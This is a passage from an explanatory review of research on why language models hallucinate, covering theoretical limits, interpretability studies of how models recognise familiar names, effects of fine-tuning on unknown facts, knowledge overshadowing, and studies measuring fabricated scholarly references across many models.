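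Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but the questions on which a model must fail may be ones that nobody asks. They also identify specific tasks that are too hard for models with limited computing time, such as listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet, of which there are over a quadrillion when n = 50. This limit is real but has little to do with inventing a birthday, and they acknowledge that their work does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing power. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* repeats the argument as a limit on models of any size, and the same objection applies.

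It also matters whether abstention counts as hallucination. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" is an error unless it is the one correct output, but in their discussion they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) explicitly counts refusal as failure, giving the example of a model asked for a sentence it cannot generate.

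Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, counts only wrong definite answers to yes-or-no questions as errors. A program can avoid all errors by abstaining, but there is a limit on how many questions it can answer. Consider the statements that a standard formal system of arithmetic can prove or disprove. No program that always gives some response can answer "yes" to all the provable statements and "no" to all the disprovable ones, even if it may abstain on everything else. An error-free program must therefore abstain on some questions that have answers. Imamura notes that this obstacle disappears for arithmetic with addition alone. It also doesn't arise for a finite set of birthdays, since a program can store them all.

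### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but deny that it explains any practical problem. Suppose users ask one question half the time, a second a quarter of the time, a third an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets the first twenty questions right and all the rest wrong makes infinitely many errors, yet users would see an error only about once in a million questions.

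Suzuki and colleagues proved that, with enough data, a suitable training method can reduce the probability of an error below any positive threshold, whatever the correct answers are. This result holds when the training examples have correct answers and come from the same distribution as users' questions. The diagonal argument therefore doesn't imply a minimum error rate and can't refute the claim that more text makes fabrication arbitrarily rare.

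The proof uses a rote memoriser, a program that stores each training question with its answer and returns an empty string for anything else. It fails only on questions it has not stored. The probability of getting such a question is the missing mass from the birthday theorem, so the memoriser improves only because more data leaves fewer questions unseen.

With 27 possible characters and questions of up to 20 characters, the proof's formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples, far more than any real corpus contains. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can avoid exponential growth in the number of examples as questions get longer in the worst case, where any string might be a question with its own unrelated answer. They stress that real models need far fewer examples, because natural language has structure that a model can exploit. That structure helps much less with arbitrary facts, although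 real questions are still a tiny fraction of all possible strings.

### A birthday that appears in no document

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's guarantee does not cover a birthday that never appears in the examples, because their adversary must eventually reveal every valid string. If the adversary withholds the date, 365 candidates that differ only in that date will always fit the examples equally well. The generator can still avoid errors by producing statements about other people. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove a version in which the adversary supplies the beginning of each string, much as a user asks a question. The generator can't change the subject in that version, but the adversary must still reveal the date eventually.

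Kalavasis and colleagues require full coverage, so the generator cannot stay silent about the person. It must be able to state the right date, and without evidence of which date that is, it can ensure this only by being able to state the wrong ones too.

Xu and colleagues' theorem does not determine whether a program gets this date right. A program that answers "3 July" is right if the person was born on 3 July, and the proof guarantees only that it would be wrong under some other possible set of facts. Imamura's result allows the program to abstain.

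Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee assumes that training examples come from the same distribution as users' questions, so any question that people keep asking eventually appears in training with its answer. That assumption fails for a birthday that people ask about but no document records. The rote memoriser would return an empty string, which counts as an error in the proof unless an empty reply is acceptable, even though it is not a false date.

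## How a model decides whether it knows a name

A language model has no list of stored questions to check, so it needs another way to detect that it lacks an answer. Researchers at Anthropic found a mechanism in one of the company's models that partly serves this purpose and relies heavily on whether the name in the question is familiar.

### A default to decline

Developers do not directly program how a model decides whether it knows a name. Models learn their own strategies during training (Anthropic, 2025, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*), so researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to find them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines this activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

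One language model was given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a conversation. It continued with "Pickleball", although the name is made up. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Pretraining rewards plausible guesses when a model completes text, but post-training had discouraged this model from guessing in conversations.

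To trace the difference, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's computations using 30 million features. A feature is a component that becomes active for a recognisable kind of text, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers worked out which features strengthened or weakened which others on a given prompt, then tested their findings by changing those features' activity in the original model.

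The conversation format alone activates "can't answer" features, which are also active when the model replies that it has too little information. An unfamiliar name, such as Batkin, strengthens them. Features linked to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport for Batkin, but the "can't answer" features outweighed them. For the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the tendency to decline, and the model answered "Basketball".

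This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested detail is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of Lindsey's co-authors. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Recognising his name seems to have been enough to suppress the default, and the model made a reasonable guess for a deep-learning researcher.

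| Question | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | activate "known answer" features | names a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
| Jordan's sport | suppress "known answer" features | sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | activate "unknown name" features | does not decline |
| A paper by Batson | activate "known answer" features | invents an answer |
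| A paper by Karpathy | strongly suppress "known answer" features | declines |

Most of these results fit the proposed mechanism. The exception is that the researchers could not make the model decline to answer in Jordan's case. They also had to change the features by much more than they normally vary, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism. They chose these cases because the method worked on them, and it gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

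### Similar features in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related features in Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two details about it right, and as unknown if the model got every detail wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then searched for features that separated known from unknown entities in all four categories. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another for the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent *20 Angry Men*.

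Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown things. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

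The researchers had found these features in the base model, which suggests that pretraining teaches a model to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones and that post-training then links that distinction to declining to answer. But a model's answers may not reflect the distinction accurately. When Gemma 2 2B was asked directly whether it was sure it knew a certain player or film, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones.

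Later work suggests that the model normally relies on these features less than earlier experiments implied. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the main effect. Strengthening the unknown-name feature raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown things. But this intervention added a change about twice as large as the model's entire internal state at that point. When they instead set the feature to a high value that it reaches on ordinary prompts, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

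They also paired 148 questions about known things with similar questions about unknown ones. The model declined to answer the unknown ones 28 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from each unknown question into its partner reproduced 12% of that difference, and copying the known-name feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

A broader measure, the average difference between the model's internal states for known and unknown names, had more influence on abstention. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this difference reproduced 89% of the gap in abstention, but removing it eliminated only 7%. In Gemma 2 2B, copying it reproduced 27% of the gap and removing it eliminated 61%. Familiarity therefore seems to affect abstention through more than one feature, and other parts of the network may compensate when researchers remove one signal.

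Che and Li did not test Claude, the model in which Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features, but the very strong changes needed in Claude raise the same doubt. Che and Li also cite Vicentino's replication in a Qwen model, where adjusting a single feature did not improve calibration and removing several increased hallucination. It is still plausible that familiar names suppress a model's default of declining to answer, but the features found so far explain only a small part of this effect.

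### Familiar names with missing details

If familiarity with a name makes a model less likely to decline to answer, a larger corpus could lead it to invent more facts about some people. A larger corpus mentions most people more often, but many of those mentions, such as film credits and lists of authors, contain no birthday. A name may become familiar long before the model memorises the person's birthday. None of these teams varied the amount of training text, so this is an inference from how the mechanism seems to work.

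Suppose a model declines to give a birthday whenever the name is unfamiliar, and invents one whenever the name is familiar but it has not memorised the date. The made-up numbers below show what could happen with 100 people as the corpus grows.

| Corpus | Familiar names | Correct dates | False dates | Abstentions | False dates ÷ questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 15 | 5 | 80 | 6% |
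| Larger | 60 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| Very large | 95 | 85 | 10 | 5 | 67% |

Accuracy rises throughout, while the number of false dates first rises and then falls. The share in the last column keeps rising because the few dates the model still lacks mostly belong to people whose names it recognises. The size of this effect in practice depends on the gap between knowing names and knowing dates, which Li measured with 1,400 obscure facts.

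This account fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that extra mentions of a subject alone did not help with rare facts. It would also explain why Jung and Gonen's models treated rare concepts much like invented ones, since both kinds of name would be unfamiliar to the models.

But a familiar name can also help a model recall what it has stored. Che and Li asked 500 pairs of questions that differed only in the name used, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Using the common name raised accuracy by 11 points. A corpus that makes a name more familiar may therefore make facts the model already holds easier to recall.

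Models may also have signals more specific than whether they recognise the name. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in another Gemma chat model that differed, before the reply began, between questions the model then answered correctly and those it got wrong. Given one question of each kind, the feature would rank them correctly about 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer based on such a signal.

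### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Post-training can also make a model invent more facts. Fine-tuning examples often come from people or other models, and so contain facts that the model being trained has never memorised. Several researchers had suspected that learning to repeat such answers teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* using PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google.

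Researchers took questions from EntityQuestions and asked a language model each one 170 times, using ten different prompts. They labelled a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and trained a copy of the model on each set.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown examples did almost no harm when the researchers stopped training after 5 to 10 passes, when the model performed best on separate questions, but they did a lot of harm after 50 passes. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on the test questions at the early stopping point and 25.8% at the end. Between the same two points, its accuracy on the facts that the original model had known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

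A simple formula summarised the results across all the training sets:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

Accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for every tenth of the training set that consisted of previously unknown facts the model had learned. It also fell, by less than half as much, on kinds of question that were not in the training set. For example, learning where an unfamiliar place is could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

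Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learned to give answers that its existing knowledge does not support. Their main experiment cannot establish this, because the model answered every question at both stages. The model replaced correct answers with false ones, which could also happen if the new facts disrupted the old ones. Zucchet and colleagues saw such disruption in a much smaller model that they fine-tuned on new biographies.

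Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, found the same decline in three other models, then tried to reverse it by adjusting one feature at a time:

| Model | Fine-tuned only on known facts | Fine-tuned only on unknown facts | After adjusting the best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% |

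Models fine-tuned on known facts also got 72–87% of the recovered facts right, depending on the model and the feature. The researchers infer that fine-tuning had blocked access to some facts without erasing them. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often store facts they cannot recall.

However, some of the recovery may be luck. Much of it came from questions about countries and capitals, and a model can get some of these right just by naming well-known places more often. The best adjustments also pushed features well past their levels in the model trained on known facts, so they did not simply undo the damage.

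A model may also give newly learned answers in unrelated contexts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work by Sun and colleagues in which such answers became much more probable even in those contexts.

### Teaching a model when to decline

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". Half of the training examples were unknown facts. After 50 passes, the two versions of the model compared as follows:

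| Label on the unknown training examples | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 34% | 21% | 44% |

The new labels cut false answers by about two-thirds and lowered accuracy by about four points. The model had the same parameters and pretraining in both cases, so the improvement did not come from a larger corpus.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why such labels carry over to new questions. A model can't easily learn the answer to each unfamiliar training question, but it can reduce its training loss by learning what kind of reply usually goes with unfamiliar questions. It then gives that kind of reply to other unfamiliar questions.

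Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were split evenly between B and C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C. When the answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A to D, the model's guesses on unfamiliar test questions were also spread evenly over all four options.

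Researchers used TriviaQA to compare models trained on different uses of "I don't know". A model trained only on true answers gave more false answers as the questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples were labelled "I don't know", the model increasingly declined to answer instead. A model trained with the same number of these labels, assigned at random, declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often. The ideal calibrated learner in the birthday theorem does the same. The labels therefore seem to help only when they mark facts the model lacks.

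Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of model answers, had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Blind guessing among four options then scores, on average,

¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75

Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining scored −3, the same as a wrong answer, but abstained when it scored 0. When abstaining scores 0, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds 60%. A similar difference in post-training may help explain why OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declines far more SimpleQA questions than o4-mini.

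The method also works for longer texts, but a second model usually has to do the scoring, and it can also be wrong about unfamiliar facts. Kang and colleagues found that a scoring model trained on GPT-3.5's output scored unfamiliar statements far too highly. They trained a more cautious scorer on output from the base model they were fine-tuning, because that model tended to make mistakes on the same subjects that were unfamiliar to the scorer. The share of true statements in biographies then rose from 47% after ordinary fine-tuning to 64%, compared with 53% using the original scorer. For plots of books and films, it rose from 45% to 80%. The model fine-tuned with the cautious scorer made at least as many true statements as the ordinary one but far fewer false ones. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the ordinary model described a small yellow dog, while the model fine-tuned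 with the cautious scorer mentioned only short films featuring puppets.

These methods all must identify what a particular model does not know, which changes with its pretraining. If developers enlarge the corpus but reuse old "I don't know" labels, they may train the new model to decline questions it can now answer. Gekhman and colleagues report that Llama 3's developers tried to match their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

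### When a common fact displaces a rarer one

A model can also give a false answer because a more common association overrides the right one. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this "knowledge overshadowing". For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea may name Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" affects the answer more than "singer" does.

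In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on small artificial corpora that contained no false statements. Each corpus paired a common pattern with a rarer one that shared most of its wording, much as "Happy New Year" is more common than "Happy Groundhog Day". Overshadowing occurs if the model completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The researchers measured it as

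R = p(common answer, given the rare prompt) / p(common answer, given the common prompt)

They varied the ratio of common to rare examples, P, from 2:1 to 100:1, and found that

R ≈ α × log(P / P_c)

where α and P_c are constants fitted to the results. R also rose when the distinctive words made up a smaller part of the prompt.

Larger models were more prone to this error. In tests of models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, R increased with the logarithm of model size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress information more efficiently and so absorb rare patterns into common ones. This trend seems to conflict with the knowledge-graph experiments, in which larger models gave fewer false answers about facts they had seen, but those experiments did not pair rare facts with common ones that were worded almost identically. The comparison of sizes also mixed several model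 families, so differences in design may account for part of the trend. R also cannot keep growing once a model almost always gives the common answer.

The formula predicts that a corpus ten times larger with the same mixture would produce just as much overshadowing, because P would not change. Adding text only about common facts would increase overshadowing, much as Liu and colleagues argued with their example of shoe brands. But Zhang and colleagues did not test this kind of corpus growth, and Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that the absolute number of documents also matters.

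One remedy requires no further training. Zhang and colleagues hide parts of the prompt to find words that have too little influence on the answer, then increase that influence as the model writes. They report a gain of 27.9% on their own test of overshadowing.

Recent commercial models make related errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that could each fit two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. In one illustration, a model must choose which physicist, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, did not formulate special relativity. It may choose Einstein because he is so strongly associated with relativity. Without web search, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models had error rates from 2.5% to 37.2%.

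The model made many of these errors even though it correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. In such cases, more documents about Fermi would not supply a missing fact, although they might make the model less likely to choose the more famous name. Each question offered only two candidates, so the error rates do not show how often the same models would name the wrong scientist if they could decline to answer.

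## Asking 38 models for scholarly references

Unlike a question with two candidate answers, a request for a list can show how often a model makes up an answer of its own, as it did when GPT-4o invented Hackergame titles. Scholarly references suit this kind of test because a model has to supply several details at once (authors, year, title, journal) and anyone can look up whether the work exists. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), who use "confabulation" to mean fabrication, asked 38 models for references on topics ranging from energy to school dropout prevention in rural areas.

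### Twenty-four topics and an automated checker

The topics came in six groups of four, each running from broad to narrow. The health group, for example, consisted of health, infectious disease, malaria prevention, and insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria. To estimate how much text the models had seen about each topic, the researchers counted the matching works in OpenAlex, an index of scholarly publications. The counts ranged from 8.6 million for energy to 32 for rural dropout prevention.

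The prompt was a request for a list of ten different references on the topic, in a standard citation format, with no other text. The models produced 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested.

A commercial service called SourceVerify then searched for each reference in OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and the registries of DOIs, the identifiers that publishers assign to articles. It compared five details with the closest match and gave the reference an authenticity score:

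authenticity = max(0, Σ w_i × v_i / Σ w_i)

Here w_i is the weight of detail i: 0.25 each for the title and the identifier, 0.20 for the authors, and 0.15 each for the year and the place of publication. The value v_i is 1 for a match, 0.5 or 0.75 for a partial match, 0 if the service could not confirm the detail, and −1 if it found a contradiction. Details that the model left out do not count.

If a model gives a real article's title, authors and journal correctly but gets the year wrong and supplies no identifier, the reference scores (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60. If the title is false but the authors, year and journal match a real article, the score is 0.33. An average of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the references are invented.

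Kimi K2, one of the 38 models under test, scored each reference as relevant to the topic (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). The researchers multiplied this score by the reference's authenticity to get its quality. Kimi K2 therefore graded its own references too, but the researchers did not use its own results to fit their main formula.

Four of the researchers checked 288 references by hand, and SourceVerify agreed with 94.4% of their ratings. Every reference it had confirmed was real. All 17 disagreements were over references to real works that it had failed to confirm, each with at least one wrong detail. Smith and colleagues conclude that false confirmations cannot have inflated the scores. That is slightly too strong, because finding no mistakes in 136 ratings of confirmed references is still compatible with an error rate of about 2%. The errors they did find lowered the models'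 scores.

### A formula for recall

The researchers fitted a formula to 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. These are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, use only some of them at a time. The formula is

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

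where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle.

For a model with 405 billion parameters and a topic with 1.22 million works, such as climate change, the sum in brackets is

1.48 × 2.61 + 0.46 × 6.09 − 5.19 ≈ 1.47

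and σ(1.47) is about 0.81. The same calculation for other sizes and for the rarest topic gives these predictions:

| Parameters | Climate change (1.22 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Smith and colleagues chose this form because of a theory that a network represents more facts than it has independent directions for, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. Frequent mentions strengthen a fact's signal, and extra parameters reduce the interference. If recall depends on the ratio of signal to interference, the logarithm of that ratio is a sum of one term for frequency and one for model size. They present this as a motivation for the formula, not a derivation, and accept that other accounts could fit the same data.

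The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality across models and topics. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. The formula was fitted to 16 models, but 37 of the 38 tended to do better on more common topics.

Much of the formula's error comes from differences between models of similar size. For a topic with 20,000 works, it predicts a quality of 0.13 for any model with 8 billion parameters. Averaged over all topics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, scored 0.36, well below Llama 3.1 70B at 0.61. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.70, compared with 0.64 for the base model, and that gain can't have come from a larger pretraining corpus.

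Reasoning before answering did not reliably help, although it had greatly improved recall in Calderon and colleagues' tests of stronger models. It raised the score of Qwen3 8B from 0.05 to 0.11, but lowered the scores of Qwen3 14B from 0.23 to 0.17 and Qwen3 32B from 0.29 to 0.21.

### Larger models or more papers

In this formula, multiplying a model's parameters by ten raises quality as much as multiplying the number of works on the topic by 1,650. A 405-billion-parameter model would need about 780 works on rural dropout prevention, instead of 32, to reach a quality of 0.50. To reach 0.90, it would need about 47 million, over five times the number of works on energy. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 240 million works to reach 0.50.

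These numbers are only weak evidence that a larger corpus would help very little, because they come from comparing different topics, and a topic with more works also has more separate facts to remember. The formula doesn't distinguish between adding ten thousand new papers on school dropout, which would mostly describe new findings, and adding ten thousand mentions of an existing paper, which would make that paper much easier to recall. It also has no term for the total amount of text a model trained on.

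Citation counts come closer to measuring how often a particular paper appears in the training text. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model. Across ten models, this median fell by about 55% for each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models therefore seem to recall more obscure papers, as Li's idea of a frequency cutoff predicts, though even 806 citations is a lot for a scholarly paper.

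Smith and colleagues also found that the frequencies of the 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, although the exponent ranged from about 1 in broad fields to 3 or 4 in niche topics. The birthday illustration, in which errors fell slowly as the corpus grew, also used an exponent of 1.24.

### Recycled surnames, altered references and real papers

Larger models made different kinds of errors from smaller ones. The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and SourceVerify could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine references on political science cited the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. These models had learned what a reference looks like and which surnames are common, much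 as Zucchet and colleagues' model learned the range of possible birthplaces before it connected any of them to a person.

In the middle of the range, models produced a mixture of correct references, real ones with altered details, and inventions. The Llama 3.1 family shows how the mixture changed:

| Parameters | Fully verified | Verified with errors, or unclear | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 30% | 28% | 42% |
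| 70 billion | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| 405 billion | 72% | 15% | 13% |

The human check suggests that about 97% of unverified references are not real. Some of the unclear references are also invented, so the last column slightly understates fabrication.

Many false references contain true parts. In a Nature feature from April 2026, Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI works on this problem, calls references that combine fragments of genuine publications "Frankenstein" citations. Models most often get wrong the details that are hardest to infer from the rest. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025) tested GPT-4o on psychiatric topics and found that 36% of the 141 references to real works had an error in the DOI, but only 15% had one in the list of authors. A DOI is close to an arbitrary fact, because knowing an article's subject and authors barely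 helps to predict it.

The highest-scoring models were similar in average quality, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 between 0.76 and 0.81 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 0.85. Smith and colleagues interpret this as the flat top of the curve, but note that the largest open models may not have reached it yet. Nobody can place the closed models on the curve because their developers do not publish the models' sizes.

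Part of this plateau reflects the relevance of the references, not invention. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest authenticity score, 0.92, but lost more points than DeepSeek V4 Pro for references that were not quite on topic. It may also have invented very few works, because real works lose authenticity points for wrong or unconfirmed details.

### The gap on rural school dropout

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many, to reach 0.90 on the second topic. They expect the real number to be higher, because mixture-of-experts models did worse in their tests than dense models of the same total size.

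The published coefficients give a lower figure. A quality of 0.90 requires the sum in brackets to equal 2.20, so

log₁₀ P = (2.20 + 5.19 − 0.46 × 1.51) / 1.48 ≈ 4.52

which is about 33 trillion parameters. Rounding of the coefficients accounts for only a small part of the difference. Both figures also extend the curve to models 80 to 120 times larger than any used to fit it, so they indicate at most that enlarging models is an expensive way to improve recall on rare topics.

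The contrast between the two scores is weaker evidence than it appears, partly because each score comes from a single request for ten references. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's quality scores had almost no correlation with how common the topic was (0.02). The researchers attribute this to the model scoring high on nearly every topic, which leaves little variation to explain. That is reasonable, but it means rural dropout prevention is an exception for this model, not part of a steady decline as topics become rarer.

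A quality of 0.43 also doesn't mean that the model invented most of the references. Ten accurate references to papers about school dropout in general would score 0.50 if Kimi K2 judged each of them partly relevant. This is quite likely when OpenAlex lists only 32 works on the exact topic, since ten is nearly a third of them. For energy, a model can pick the ten works it has memorised best out of millions. Broad topics are therefore easier for a reason unrelated to how often any one paper appears in the training corpus. Miao and Kearns's models could similarly avoid errors in free writing by keeping to facts they had memorised.

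### No room to decline

The prompt required ten references and forbade commentary, which left the models almost no way to abstain or warn that they were unsure. The researchers recorded only one refusal, by GPT-5 Nano on biometric voter registration. DeepSeek V3 also returned no references on school dropout, and the smallest models accounted for most of the other missing references.

Llama 3.1 8B shows how much this could matter. It rarely answered Jung and Gonen's questions about invented names, but 42% of its references here were unverified. The tasks also differ in that school dropout and malaria are real, familiar subjects, and familiarity may itself make a model less likely to decline. Still, the study measures what models can recall and what they produce when they can't recall a reference but must give one, so it can't show how often they would invent references if they were allowed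 to list only three, or none.

The study is also observational, since the researchers did not train otherwise identical models on different amounts of text about, say, rural schools. Larger models often come from later generations with better training data, so some of the apparent effect of size may be due to the data. The researchers had no access to any model's training corpus, so they used the number of works in OpenAlex as a rough substitute for the amount of text on each topic. They acknowledge that only controlled pretraining, as in the experiments on invented biographies, could establish that topic frequency causes better recall. They tested only English topics and one wording of the prompt.

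Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so he has a financial interest in a service that is useful only if people encounter false references. He also designed the study and ran the verifications. To limit the conflict, the other four authors did the paper's human check without using his ratings. The researchers also scored references only by whether the title belonged to a real paper, and the curve fitted equally well. That score still relied on SourceVerify, but the researchers have published the checked references from the open models for others to test.

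### Recent models on an older test

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder asked two versions of ChatGPT for short papers on 42 questions of the kind first-year students write about, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. Each paper had to cite at least five scholarly works. GPT-3.5 cited 222 works, 55% of which did not exist. GPT-4 cited nearly twice as many, 18% of which did not exist, but it invented 70% of the 23 book chapters it cited.

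Queen and Zou (2026) repeated this test in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, a Stanford University study of 50 widely cited findings about language models. They ran the original tests on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend and estimated how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They classified a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had become stronger.

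Invented citations were among the expired findings. Queen and Zou report that recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely produced any, though some models still did. A finding labelled "expired" could still have a rate as high as 11%, a fifth of the original 55%. But Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, describes the best current models as at or close to zero.

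This seems to contradict a study in which even the best models fell well short of a perfect score, but the two differ in several ways:

| | Smith and colleagues | Walters and Wilder's test, as repeated by Queen and Zou |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models tested | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Topics | from very broad to very narrow | broad essay questions |
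| Request | ten references and nothing else | an essay citing at least five works |
| What counts against a model | inventions, wrong details, poor relevance | works that do not exist |

The last row probably matters most. Walters and Wilder counted a work as real if its title and authors nearly matched an actual publication, even if the journal or year was wrong. In their test, 16% of GPT-4's references to real works gave the wrong date, an error that loses points under Smith and colleagues' scoring. A model that invented no references could therefore still score well below 1 in the larger study.

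Access to search could also produce near-zero fabrication rates without any improvement in memory. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, checked 100 references from academic search tools and concluded that such tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. Smith and colleagues set out to measure recall from memory. Queen and Zou say they used the same setup as each original study, which suggests that their models also worked from memory, but any model that could search would have had a much easier task.

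The two studies therefore don't conflict. Smith and colleagues' formula predicts good recall when a very large model writes about a well-covered topic, as it does in the essay test, which also lets the model choose a handful of famous works. Queen and Zou classify hallucinations in niche domains as a finding that has weakened but not expired. This is consistent with fabrication shifting to more obscure subjects as models improve, although it comes from a different test. The fall from 55% can't be attributed to more training text, because the models also differ in size, post-training and ability to reason. A direct test would give the newest models the 24 topics without access to search, let them list fewer than ten works, and count only the works that do not exist.

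Invented references are becoming more common in published research. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references from 2025 were hallucinated. A separate audit in *The Lancet*, reported by Fortune (2026), found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Some of these invented references have causes other than AI.

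These numbers can rise even as models invent fewer references per request, because far more researchers now use language models and not all of them use the newest ones. Papers published in early 2026 also contain references generated months earlier, with models older than those that did best in Queen and Zou's test.

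## 1,400 obscure facts put to 201 models

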